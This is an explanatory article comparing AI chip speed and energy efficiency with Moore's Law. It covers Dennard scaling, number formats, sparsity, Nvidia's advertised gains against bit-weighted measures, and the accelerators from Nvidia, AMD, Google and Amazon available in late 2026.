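# How fast AI chips have improved: performance per chip and energy per operation compared with Moore's Law

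## Moore's Law, power limits and the chips that run AI

An AI accelerator is a chip designed or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind today's AI systems. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made to draw computer graphics. Google makes its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). The usual yardstick for progress in chips is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny electrical switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. AI chips have improved faster than that. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs on the main kinds of AI arithmetic doubled in less than two years.

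A chip's speed and its transistor count can grow at different rates, and the gap depends heavily on which measure of speed one uses. It also depends on power, which since the mid-2000s has limited a chip's computing at least as much as the number of transistors that fit on it.

### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he asked how many components (transistors, resistors and so on) a chip should hold to minimize the cost per component. With too few, the cost of the silicon and its package is spread over only a handful of parts, and with too many, defects ruin too large a share of the chips. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.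 He based the forecast on five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Ten years later the annual doubling had more or less held. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, nevertheless expected it to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, and that slower version is what people now call Moore's Law. It has lasted remarkably well. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* puts the average microprocessor at 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021. (The same page dates the two-year doubling to 1965, which is a decade too early.)

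One formula turns a pair of numbers like that into a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every T years grows over t years by a ratio of 2^(t/T). Take logarithms, rearrange, and the result is:

T = t × ln 2 / ln(ratio)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. For the microprocessors the ratio is about 25 million and t is 50 years, so T = 50 × 0.693 / 17.04, or 2.03 years.

Doubling every two years for ten years means five doublings, a gain of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 times. For that gain, the formula gives 10 × 0.693 / ln 32 = 6.93 / 3.47 = 2 years, as expected. For a thousandfold gain in ten years, it gives 10 × 0.693 / ln 1,000 = 6.93 / 6.91, or almost exactly one year. Halving the doubling time from two years to one therefore raises the gain over a decade from 32 times to about 1,000 times.

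### Density, cost and speed

People often use "Moore's Law" for claims about density, cost or speed. Each of these can change at its own rate.

Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre, so a bigger chip can hold more transistors at the same density. Moore's 1975 paper broke down the growth in transistors per chip since 1959, a factor of about 65,000. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer circuits and devices that wasted less of the surface. Finer lines and better designs together therefore raised density about 3,200-fold.

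Cost per transistor once fell steadily, by 20–30% a year in the industry's first era according to TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore*. Or-Bach, the chief executive of the chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the decline had ended with the 28-nanometre manufacturing generation, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC brought to mass production in 2012. Or-Bach had a commercial interest in the argument, because MonolithIC 3D works on stacking circuits in three dimensions as an alternative to shrinking them. But Milind Shah of Google reached the same conclusion in 2023, and Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Shah's figures showed the cost rising since 2012. Transistor counts kept rising, so Moore's Law has continued to hold for counts without the falling costs that Moore began with.

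Kwon (2026), in *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁*, reports that TSMC's next major process, due for mass production in 2028, is about 20% denser than the company's 2-nanometre process and either 10–15% faster or 25–30% lower in power. Chip designers must choose between the extra speed and the power saving. For about three decades they did not need to choose, because smaller transistors were also faster and used less power.

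### Dennard scaling

A chip computes by switching transistors on and off. Each switch charges or discharges a small stretch of wiring, and the energy this takes is proportional to the wiring's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage. Multiply by the number of switches per second and the result is the chip's active power:

power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

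In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) proposed shrinking transistors by dividing every dimension and voltage by the same factor and multiplying the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct by that factor. To test this, they built transistors at full size and at one-fifth scale. Once they rescaled the small transistor's voltages and currents by five, its current-voltage curves nearly matched those of the full-size one.

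The industry routinely applied the scaling recipe of Dennard and colleagues, shrinking transistor dimensions to about 0.7 times their previous size in each generation. The table works through one such generation, first with the voltage falling as they prescribed and then with the voltage unchanged.

| Change in one generation | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 2× | 2× |
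| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7× | 0.7× |
| Voltage | 0.7× | 1× |
| Energy per switch | 0.35× | 0.7× |
| Frequency | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Power per mm² | 1× | 2× |

In the middle column, twice as many transistors run 40% faster on the same power. *The Future of Microprocessors* (Borkar and Chien, 2011) calls this scaling "almost too good to be true". The right-hand column is roughly what the industry has faced since the mid-2000s. Without extra power, a designer who wants the higher frequency can run only half of the chip.

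Supply voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor switches on at a certain voltage, called its threshold, but a little current gets through below it because at ordinary temperatures a few electrons have enough energy to cross the barrier meant to stop them. *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a report by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, estimates that this leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold is lowered. Thresholds started near 800 millivolts, where leakage was so small that designers could ignore it for decades. By that rule, lowering the threshold to 300 millivolts multiplies leakage by 100,000, and by the 90-nanometre generation leakage had become a noticeable part of chip power. Thresholds could not fall further without wasting a lot of power. Supply voltage had to stay up too, because a transistor's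 speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold.

This was predictable in principle. Dennard and colleagues had reported in 1974 that transistor behaviour below the threshold voltage was the one thing that did not scale, and that making it scale would require running the chip at a proportionally lower absolute temperature.

*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) gives a rule of thumb that, from the mid-1990s, supply voltage fell in proportion to the size of a chip's features, at about 10 volts per micrometre. On that trend a 90-nanometre chip would have run at 0.9 volts, but the 90-nanometre Pentium 4 that Intel launched in November 2004 ran at 1.2 to 1.425 volts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade At The Ceiling*. Because switching energy rises with the square of the voltage, each switch in that chip used 1.8 to 2.5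 times as much energy as it would have at 0.9 volts.

### Why clocks stopped, and what designers did next

That Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, or 3.8 billion clock ticks a second. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, records that Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at no more than 740 kilohertz. Clock speeds had thus doubled about every 2.7 years for 33 years. They then stayed close to the Pentium 4's, although some forecasters in 2002 had expected 30 gigahertz by 2010.

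Faster clocks were also part of the cause. Dennard scaling allowed for clocks 1.4 times as fast in each generation, but designers had been roughly doubling clock speeds, partly by having the chip do less work in each cycle. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that power per unit of area rose 30-fold as a result, even though voltages were mostly falling as expected during those years. When voltages stopped falling, processors were already close to the practical limit of air cooling, which the National Research Council put at about 130 watts per chip.

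Raising speed at a fixed power requires using less energy per instruction, but fast single processors use more. After removing the effects of manufacturing progress, the National Research Council found that Intel's Pentium 4 was about 6 times faster than the i486, a processor several generations older, but used 23 times the power, or nearly 4 times as much energy per instruction. Several simpler processors, or cores, on one chip can do more work on the same power than one complex core. By a rule of thumb called Pollack's Rule, doubling the transistors in a single core makes it only about 40% faster, whereas using the extra transistors for a second core can up to double the work done. However, the software has to be split into parts that run at the same time, and a lot of ordinary software can't be split this way.

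Specialised circuits offer larger gains in energy efficiency. A general-purpose processor spends much of its energy fetching instructions, selecting the next operation and moving values in and out of storage, and a circuit with one fixed job can skip most of that. Borkar and Chien cite hardwired units that were 50 to 500 times as energy-efficient as general-purpose designs. The National Research Council compared older chips from similar manufacturing generations and found an advantage of about a thousandfold. But designing a custom chip cost $20–50 million at the time, which made sense only for a product with a huge market. Neural networks turned out to have such a market, and Del Sozzo and colleagues put the market value of Nvidia, the dominant supplier, at $4.5 trillion in early 2026.

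### The arithmetic inside a neural network

A layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers. To produce each output, it multiplies every input by a weight (a number set during training) and adds up the products. Each output has its own set of weights. The basic step is a multiply-and-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. By convention, it counts as two operations.

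A layer's weights can be arranged in one grid and many lists of inputs side by side in another, so that computing the whole layer is a matrix multiplication. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that multiplications of this kind are the core of AI computation.

Matrix multiplication suits a parallel chip because no output depends on any other, so thousands of circuits can work at once. It also reuses its inputs many times. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns produces a million outputs, each needing 1,000 multiply-and-adds. That is a billion multiply-and-adds, or two billion operations, on two million input numbers. Each input is used in 1,000 multiply-and-adds, so a chip that stores it near the arithmetic circuits can fetch it once and reuse it. The sequence of steps is also known in advance, so the chip doesn't need most of the machinery a conventional processor uses to guess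 what comes next.

GPUs suited this work almost by accident, because colouring millions of pixels also means repeating the same sums many times. A GPU issues one instruction to a large group of small cores, each working on different data, so the whole group shares the overhead of handling it. Google's TPU goes further, devoting much of the chip to a single large block of multiply-and-add circuits. Jouppi, Young and colleagues report in *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* that TPUs improved performance per watt on neural networks in Google's data centres roughly 50-fold. This is Google's own figure, but it is at the low end of the range that Borkar and Chien give for hardwired circuits.

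### Reading a chip's specifications

Manufacturers rate AI chips in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. (Floating point is the computer's version of scientific notation.) The data sheet lists the peak rate, which is twice the number of multiply-and-add circuits multiplied by the clock frequency. A chip with 10,000 such circuits at 1.5 gigahertz has a peak of 30 trillion FLOP/s. Real programs run below the peak because they don't keep every circuit busy on every clock tick.

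A peak performance figure is hard to interpret without knowing the number format, which is how the chip stores each number in bits. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, FP16 and BF16 use 16, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Shorter formats are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less memory, and the same chip can usually do more operations per second in them. Claims about speed often mix formats, including some made in support of Huang's Law. This law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, is the claim that GPU performance on AI work more than doubles every two years.

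Thermal design power (TDP) is the heat, in watts, that a chip's cooling must remove. A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so TDP approximates its power use, though actual consumption varies with the workload. Del Sozzo and colleagues use TDP to compare chips from 2025 and find that a top Nvidia GPU draws 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power as top server and workstation processors from Intel and AMD.

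Dividing power by operations per second gives the energy per operation, usually in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A 1,000-watt chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second spends one picojoule on each, including its share of the energy for moving data around. The same relation read the other way gives the ceiling on speed:

operations per second = power / energy per operation

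A faster chip must therefore either draw more power or use less energy per operation. Koomey's law is the observation that computations per joule have also doubled at regular intervals. To become 32 times faster in ten years at a constant 1,000 watts, the chip in the example would have to cut its energy per operation from one picojoule to about 0.03.

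## How much faster AI chips have become

According to Nvidia's specifications, its top data-centre GPU became 17 times faster at 32-bit operations between the K20X of November 2012 and the H100 of September 2022. That is a doubling every 2.4 years, which is slower than Moore's Law. The same specifications give a 1,000-fold increase, or a doubling every year, when the K20X's speed at 32-bit operations is compared with the H100's speed at 8-bit operations.

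### Trends in 32-bit and 16-bit speed

In 2022 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated growth rates in FP32 performance from 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Speed doubled every 2.31 years and speed per dollar every 2.46 years. The 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used improved slightly faster, doubling in speed every 2.00 years, but Epoch suspected that this partly reflected laboratories buying better GPUs over time. The GPUs that offered the most speed per dollar in each month improved more slowly, doubling in speed every 2.69 years. None of these groups improved faster than Moore's Law, and all improved far more slowly than Huang's Law, which Epoch took to mean a doubling every 1.08 years and judged "strongly overstated".

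A 2019 estimate by Bergal, cited by Epoch, had already suggested that the choice of operation mattered. In that estimate, FP32 speed per dollar doubled every 4.4 years, but 16-bit speed per dollar doubled every 1.8 years, counting combined multiply-and-add instructions. Epoch discounted the faster figure because it thought that figure rested on only nine data points.

Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the 2022 study, later decided that FP32 had been the wrong thing to measure. It leaves out narrower number formats and matrix units, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction. (Nvidia introduced its version, the tensor core, in 2017.) Hobbhahn still considered the study's numbers accurate, but thought effective computing power had probably grown faster than Moore's Law.

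The follow-up, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), covered 47 accelerators that researchers had used in AI experiments since 2010. FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years (plausible range 2.1 to 2.6), while transistor counts doubled every 2.89 years (2.49 to 3.33). FP32 speed probably grew faster than transistor counts, but not by a wide margin, since the ranges overlap slightly.

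Epoch also compared different number formats on the same chip. Chips with dedicated circuits were on average about 8 times as fast in 16-bit floating point as in FP32, 13 times as fast with 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) and 18 times as fast with 4-bit whole numbers. On the H100, the gain was about 15 times at 16 bits and 30 times at 8 bits. A trend line through FP32 speeds doesn't include these gains, and an eightfold gain alone equals three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the FP32 rate.

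Epoch has since also fitted a trend to 16-bit speeds. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) put the growth at 36% a year, or about 22-fold in a decade, compared with 32-fold for Moore's Law. The estimate changes as Epoch adds chips. In 2025 The Chip Letter, a newsletter on the history of computing, quoted it as 32% a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years.

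The 16-bit estimate is hard to interpret. Epoch AI's database now lists more than 180 accelerators, including small chips as well as flagships. Nvidia's L4 from 2023, for example, does about as many ordinary 16-bit operations per second as the flagship V100 did in 2017. The data behind the estimate also mix two kinds of speed. Epoch AI's FP16 series lists the V100 and the H100 at the speed of their ordinary cores, but the 2024 B200 at the speed of its matrix units, which is many times higher.

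Comparing only the 16-bit matrix speed of Nvidia's flagship chips gives a cleaner measure of progress. The V100 reached 125 trillion operations per second in June 2017, and Rubin, Nvidia's newest GPU in late 2026, reaches 4,000 trillion. That 32-fold increase is five doublings in about 9.4 years, or one every 1.9 years, which is consistent with the doubling time of under two years that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. So with the number format and circuit type held fixed, flagship AI chips have improved at roughly the pace of Moore's Law.

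### Nvidia's series of claims

Nvidia's own figures are much higher. At a company conference in 2018, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia's GPUs had made certain molecular simulations run 25 times faster in five years, compared with ten times under Moore's Law. According to The Chip Letter, Huang said there was "a new law going on", and journalists called it Huang's Law. A 25-fold gain in five years is a doubling every 1.08 years. Huang's figure for Moore's Law was high, since doubling every two years gives only a 5.7-fold gain in five years. His example was also a scientific program, not an AI one.

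In 2020, Christopher Mims applied the claim to AI chips, writing in the *Wall Street Journal* that their performance more than doubles every two years. He called this Huang's Law. His evidence came from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who put the gain between November 2012 and May 2020 at 317 times. That is a doubling every 0.9 years, far faster than Mims's definition requires. Huang's Law can therefore mean two different claims, and a chip line that doubles in speed every 1.5 years would meet Mims's version but not Huang's.

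Dally has continued the series, claiming a gain of 1,000 times in ten years in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) and 5,000 times in twelve years in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024). Both presentations start from the K20X at 3.94 trillion operations per second. The chart's axis is labelled as 8-bit operations, but 3.94 trillion is the K20X's FP32 speed, and the number format changes several times over the series.

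The table below lists Dally's figures and the operation each one refers to, and adds Rubin from Nvidia's specifications. "Sparse" figures are for structured sparsity, in which a fixed share of the weights, usually two in every four, are zero and the chip skips them. This doubles the advertised peak. "Dense" figures are for no skipping. The last column gives bit-weighted performance, which is peak operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, so two 16-bit operations count the same as one 32-bit operation.

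| Chip | Advertised peak (trillion operations/s) | Operation counted | Advertised gain over K20X | Dense, bit-weighted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 3.94 | FP32 | 1× | 1× |
| M40 (2015) | 6.84 | FP32 | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| P100 (2016) | 21.2 | FP16 | 5.4× | 2.7× |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | FP16, matrix units | 32× | 16× |
| Quadro RTX 8000 (2018) | 261 | INT8, matrix units | 66× | 17× |
| A100 (2020) | 1,248 | INT8, matrix units, sparse | 317× | 40× |
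| H100 (2022) | 4,000 | FP8, matrix units, sparse | 1,015× | 127× |
| B200 (2024) | 20,000 | FP4, matrix units, sparse | 5,076× | 317× |
| Rubin (2026) | 50,000 | FP4, matrix units, sparse | 12,690× | 1,110× |

Between the V100 and the Quadro RTX 8000, advertised speed doubled but bit-weighted speed barely changed, because nearly all of the gain came from switching to numbers half as long. Nvidia's advertised speeds reached 317 times the baseline in 2020 and 1,000 times in 2022. Bit-weighted speeds reached those levels about four years later, in 2024 and 2026.

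The word "chip" can now also mean more than one die, or piece of silicon. The H100 has one die. The B200 joins two, each about as large as the manufacturing equipment allows, and Nvidia sells the pair as one GPU. The B200's bit-weighted speed is 2.5 times the H100's, but only 1.25 times as high per die.

Nvidia's latest claim, according to the hardware news site Wccftech, is a gain of 40 million times in ten years for Vera Rubin, a platform made up of whole racks of equipment. Over the same decade, the advertised speed of a single GPU rose about 2,400 times from the P100 to Rubin. The remaining factor of about 17,000 must come from something other than the peak speed of each GPU, such as using more GPUs.

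In 2020 Joel Hruska of ExtremeTech argued that Huang's Law could not exist independently of Moore's Law, that eight years of data were too few to establish a law, and that chip designers were using up the easy improvements. Hruska proposed waiting until 2030 to see whether the trend lasted. The Chip Letter replied that manufacturing explained only a small part of the gain, and suggested a weaker law under which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's Law, but by a shrinking margin.

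The chips since 2022 allow a partial test. From the H100 to Rubin, about 4.2 years, advertised speed doubled every 1.1 years and bit-weighted speed every 1.3 years. Bit-weighted speed grew slightly faster than in the decade before, which seems to count against the weaker law, but that pace depended on Rubin having two dies. Per die, bit-weighted speed doubled only every 1.9 years, about the pace of Moore's Law. Hruska's worry about easy improvements looks reasonable on this evidence, though putting more silicon in each package has so far offset the slowdown.

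### Comparing the K20X with later chips

The independent studies and Nvidia's claims agree when the same two chips are compared by several measures. The K20X has 7.1 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion. Epoch's database, which takes its figures mainly from manufacturers' data sheets, lists FP32 speeds of 3.9 trillion operations per second for the K20X and 67 trillion for the H100. Dally's 2023 presentation gives speeds for the H100's matrix units of 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits, and double those speeds with sparsity.

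A chip's bit-weighted speed is the number of operations it does per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The K20X scores 3.94 trillion × 32, or 126 trillion. The H100 scores 2,000 trillion × 8, or 16,000 trillion, which is 127 times as much. Using the H100's 16-bit speed gives the same result, because it does exactly half as many operations on numbers twice as long.

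The next table gives the doubling time for each ratio, calculated over 9.86 years for the H100 and 14 years for Rubin. Rubin has 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

| What is counted | K20X to H100 | Doubling time | K20X to Rubin | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 11× | 2.8 years | 47× | 2.5 years |
| FP32 speed | 17× | 2.4 years | 33× | 2.8 years |
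| Bit-weighted speed, dense | 127× | 1.4 years | 1,110× | 1.4 years |
| 16-bit speed, dense, against FP32 | 254× | 1.2 years | 1,015× | 1.4 years |
| 8-bit speed, dense, against FP32 | 508× | 1.1 years | 4,442× | 1.2 years |
| Advertised peak, sparse, against FP32 | 1,015× | 1.0 years | 12,690× | 1.0 years |

The first two doubling times for the H100 are close to Epoch's 2023 estimates of 2.89 years for transistors and 2.3 years for FP32 speed. The last row shows Nvidia's thousandfold gain. All of these numbers are correct, and people disagree only about which row to use.

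The H100's ordinary cores are 17 times as fast as the K20X's. Moving the work to matrix units at 16 bits multiplies that speedup by 15, to about 254. Switching to 8-bit numbers doubles it to 508, and assuming sparsity doubles it again to 1,015. Dally attributes only a factor of about 2.5 in the total to better manufacturing processes.

These GPUs have outpaced Moore's Law in speed, but their transistor counts have fallen behind it. Doubling every two years would have given the H100 about 30 times as many transistors as the K20X, and Rubin 128 times as many. The H100 has 11 times as many, and Rubin has 47 times as many, even with two dies.

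Rubin also supports Hobbhahn's change of mind. From the H100 to Rubin, the transistor count rose 4.2 times and bit-weighted speed 8.75 times, but FP32 speed did not quite double. Nvidia has put most of the added capacity into other things, so FP32 speed measures a part of the chip that matters less and less for AI.

### Whether to count a 4-bit operation as a full operation

The case for counting every operation equally, however short its numbers, is that users want answers, and a neural network's design fixes how many multiply-and-adds each answer takes. If a network works as well with 4-bit numbers as with 32-bit ones, a chip that performs ten times as many operations per second at 4 bits than it does at 32 bits can produce up to ten times as many answers in the same time.

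There is decent evidence that AI tolerates low-precision numbers. Epoch's 2023 study cites several papers showing that they are enough for both developing and running models. Google's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the output of the matrix units in its new training chip while large models stay accurate. It also halves the data the chip moves compared with 8 bits. Google is selling the chip, but it also trains its own models on TPUs, so poor accuracy would hurt it too.

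A 4-bit operation is a much smaller piece of work than a 32-bit one. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with more than four billion for 32 bits. Dally's 2023 presentation shows that, in an older manufacturing process, a multiplier circuit takes up 282 square micrometres for 8-bit whole numbers and 3,495 for 32-bit ones. A designer who replaces one large multiplier with twelve small ones gets twelve times as many operations per second from the same silicon, with no improvement in the underlying technology. Counting small and large operations equally therefore greatly exaggerates how fast chip technology has advanced.

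Short numbers can also make a model less accurate. Epoch noted in 2023 that training often used longer formats for this reason. Nvidia now gives Rubin a 4-bit rating for training too, so training has begun to use shorter formats, but they still lose precision. Le Fil IA's *AWS présente Trainium4* (2026), an automated summary of an Amazon post, reports that current 4-bit formats deliver only about three bits of effective precision. Amazon has an interest in this claim because it is promoting a new encoding that it says recovers 98% of the four bits. If the estimate is right, Rubin's bit-weighted gain over the K20X with 4-bit numbers is about 830 times rather than 1,110.

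Bit-weighting is an imperfect compromise between the two views. It reflects how much data a chip must move, which is proportional to the number of bits, but not how large the circuits must be. In Dally's example, a number four times as long needs a multiplier twelve times as large. Bit-weighting also counts a 32-bit operation as four 8-bit operations even when the extra bits don't benefit the network.

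The bit-weighted dense figure is probably the best single measure of how far chip design has outpaced growth in transistor counts, and it implies a doubling about every 1.4 years. For how much faster a particular network could run, a better measure is the number of dense operations in the shortest format the network tolerates. By that measure, the H100's gain is 254 times for work that needs 16 bits and 508 times for work that needs only 8. The sparse figure applies only to networks that still work with half of their weights set to zero in the required pattern.

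*Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory survey of more than 100 accelerators, makes a similar compromise. It usually plots each accelerator's peak performance in 8-bit integer or 16-bit floating-point format, because those formats give most accelerators the best combination of speed and accuracy when running trained models.

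### The newest chips in late 2026

Reading the specifications of current chips requires the same care. The table gives peak speeds in petaFLOP/s (thousand trillion operations per second).

| Chip | Status in late 2026 | Dense peak | Sparse peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | On sale | 35 (FP4), 17.5 (FP8), 4 (16-bit) | 50 (FP4) |
| AMD MI455X | In production | 40 (FP4), if the figure is dense | 40 (FP4), if the figure is sparse |
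| Google Ironwood | On sale | 4.6 (FP8) | – |
| Google TPU 8t | Announced | 12.6 (FP4) | – |
| Google TPU 8i | Announced | 10.1 (FP4) | – |
| Amazon Trainium3 | On sale | 2.5 (FP8) | – |

NVIDIA labels Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s for running models as a sparse rating and its 35 petaFLOP/s for training them as a dense one. The sparse rating is only 1.43 times the dense one, rather than the usual two. Tom's Hardware reports the two figures as improvements of 5 and 3.5 times over Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. Both ratios imply a Blackwell speed of 10 petaFLOP/s, which is its dense rating, so the fivefold improvement compares a sparse rating with a dense one. Dally's presentation gives the B200 a sparse peak of 20 petaFLOP/s, which makes Rubin 2.5 times as fast when both ratings are sparse.

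Rubin also gains more speed from lower-precision numbers than its predecessors did. Its 8-bit speed is more than four times its 16-bit speed, compared with twice on the H100. For developers who still need 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the B300, the 2025 Blackwell chip, which is a much smaller gain than the FP4 figures suggest.

AMD's main competitor to Rubin is the MI455X, which replaces the MI355X at the top of AMD's range (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026, *AMD’s Instinct MI455X*). It has 320 billion transistors and reaches up to 40 petaFLOP/s in FP4, according to Mujtaba (2026, *AMD Unleashes Instinct MI455X GPU*), who doesn't specify whether that speed is dense or sparse. If it is dense, the MI455X is slightly faster than Rubin in FP4. If it is sparse with the usual doubling, the dense speed is 20 petaFLOP/s and Rubin is well ahead. In July, AMD announced full-scale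 production of racks holding 72 of these chips (ServerNews, 2026, *AMD запустила стоечную платформу Helios AI с 72 Instinct MI455X*). In November, it added the MI450X, which has less memory but keeps the same rack throughput (Peddie, 2026, *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*).

Google announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for running models in April 2026. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* promised general availability by the end of the year. In November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both as "coming soon", and the newest TPU that customers could rent was Ironwood, at 4.6 petaFLOP/s per chip, or 42.5 exaFLOP/s for a group of 9,216 chips.

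The number format for the TPU 8i's peak speed is uncertain. Gupta and Mugazambi list 10.1 petaFLOP/s in FP4, but heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports 11.6 exaFLOP/s in FP8 for 1,152 chips, which is also 10.1 petaFLOP/s per chip. Either the chip is no faster in FP4 than in FP8, or one of the labels is wrong. If the FP8 label is right, the chip's bit-weighted speed is twice what the FP4 figure implies.

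Amazon's Trainium3 is the slowest chip in the table, but Amazon links 144 of them into one system, and a chip's peak speed doesn't measure its price or power use. On 1 December 2026 Amazon announced the Trainium3SR, a variant for running models quickly (Dotson, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, 2026). Trainium3's successor, Trainium4, is due in the second half of 2027. Amazon now promises that it will have ten times Trainium3's computing performance; a year earlier, the target was six times (智东西, *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座*, 2026). If the tenfold figure compares 4-bit operations on the new chip with 8-bit operations on the old one, the bit-weighted gain will be five times.

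## Narrower number formats and skipped zeros

Nvidia's advertised speed is for 32-bit numbers on the K20X and 4-bit numbers on Rubin. The shorter format directly accounts for a factor of 8 in the advertised 12,690-fold gain, and counting skipped zeros adds another factor of 1.4. How much of this gain developers can use depends on whether their models still work with such short numbers.

### The parts of a floating-point number

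A floating-point number has three parts. The sign takes one bit, the exponent sets the size of the number as a power of two, and the fraction holds the binary digits after the point:

value = ± 1.fraction × 2^exponent

The leading bit is 1 for every number except those closest to zero, so the chip doesn't store it. FP32 therefore has 24 significant bits, although its fraction is 23 bits long.

The number 2.75, for example, is 1.375 × 2¹, and 1.375 in binary is 1.011. FP8 has three fraction bits and stores the number exactly, but FP4 has only one and rounds it to 3.

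| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Significant bits | Significant bits, squared | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 24 | 576 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 121 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 64 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 448 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The documentation of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, gives the FP32 layout, and *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?* gives the two 16-bit layouts. WikiChip gives the ranges of these three formats, and Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives the figures for FP8 and FP4. A second version of FP8 has one more exponent bit and one fewer fraction bit.

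Google designed BF16 by shortening FP32's fraction and keeping its exponent the same length. Neural networks need a wide range of values more than they need many digits of precision, and Google Cloud reports that in its experience BF16 works as well as FP32. FP4 has very little range or precision. It can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

### Why shorter numbers take so much less silicon

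A chip multiplies two numbers much as people do on paper, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other and adding up the results. FP32 numbers have 24 significant bits, so multiplying two of them takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products, compared with 11 × 11 = 121 for FP16. The chip only has to add the exponents, which is much easier, so the area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits.

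Real circuits follow this rule quite closely. Dally's 2023 presentation lists areas of 7,700 square micrometres for a 32-bit floating-point multiplier and 1,640 for a 16-bit one, in an older manufacturing process. The 32-bit multiplier is 4.7 times as large, close to the 4.8 calculated from the squares in the table. This rule may be why Dally credits shorter formats with a 32-fold gain up to the B200, although the number of bits fell only eightfold.

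But a multiply-and-add also needs an adder. In the same list, a 32-bit floating-point adder takes 4,184 square micrometres and a 16-bit one takes 1,360. Together, a multiplier and adder therefore take 11,884 square micrometres at 32 bits and 3,000 at 16 bits, so halving the bits would give about four times as many operations from the same area. If the chip multiplies in 16 bits but keeps the running total in 32, the multiplier and adder take 5,824 square micrometres, and the gain is only about a factor of two.

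Manufacturers usually advertise twice the throughput when the length of the numbers is halved, as Nvidia does for the H100 at 8 bits compared with 16. At these lengths, the multiplier is no longer the largest part of the circuit. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) estimates that an FP8 circuit needs 53% more gates than one for 8-bit whole numbers if it adds in 16 bits, and 183% more if it adds in 32.

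Chips that support several formats also waste part of each multiplier. By the square rule, the area of one FP8 multiplier should hold four FP4 multipliers. *DHFP-PE* (2026) describes an FP8 multiplier that splits into only two, because half of its one-bit products would mix digits from unrelated numbers and the circuit has to switch them off. Designers can make FP4 faster by giving it more silicon of its own. Nvidia's GB200 runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8, and the later GB300 runs it three times as fast.

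### Speed-ups on the same chip

Epoch AI found average speed-ups over FP32 of about 8 times at 16 bits, 13 times at 8 bits and 18 times at 4 bits. These are much larger than the 2, 4 and 8 times expected if speed doubled each time the number of bits halved. Epoch AI also measured a speed-up of about 5 times for TF32, a 19-bit Nvidia format that keeps FP32's exponent but shortens its fraction to 10 bits.

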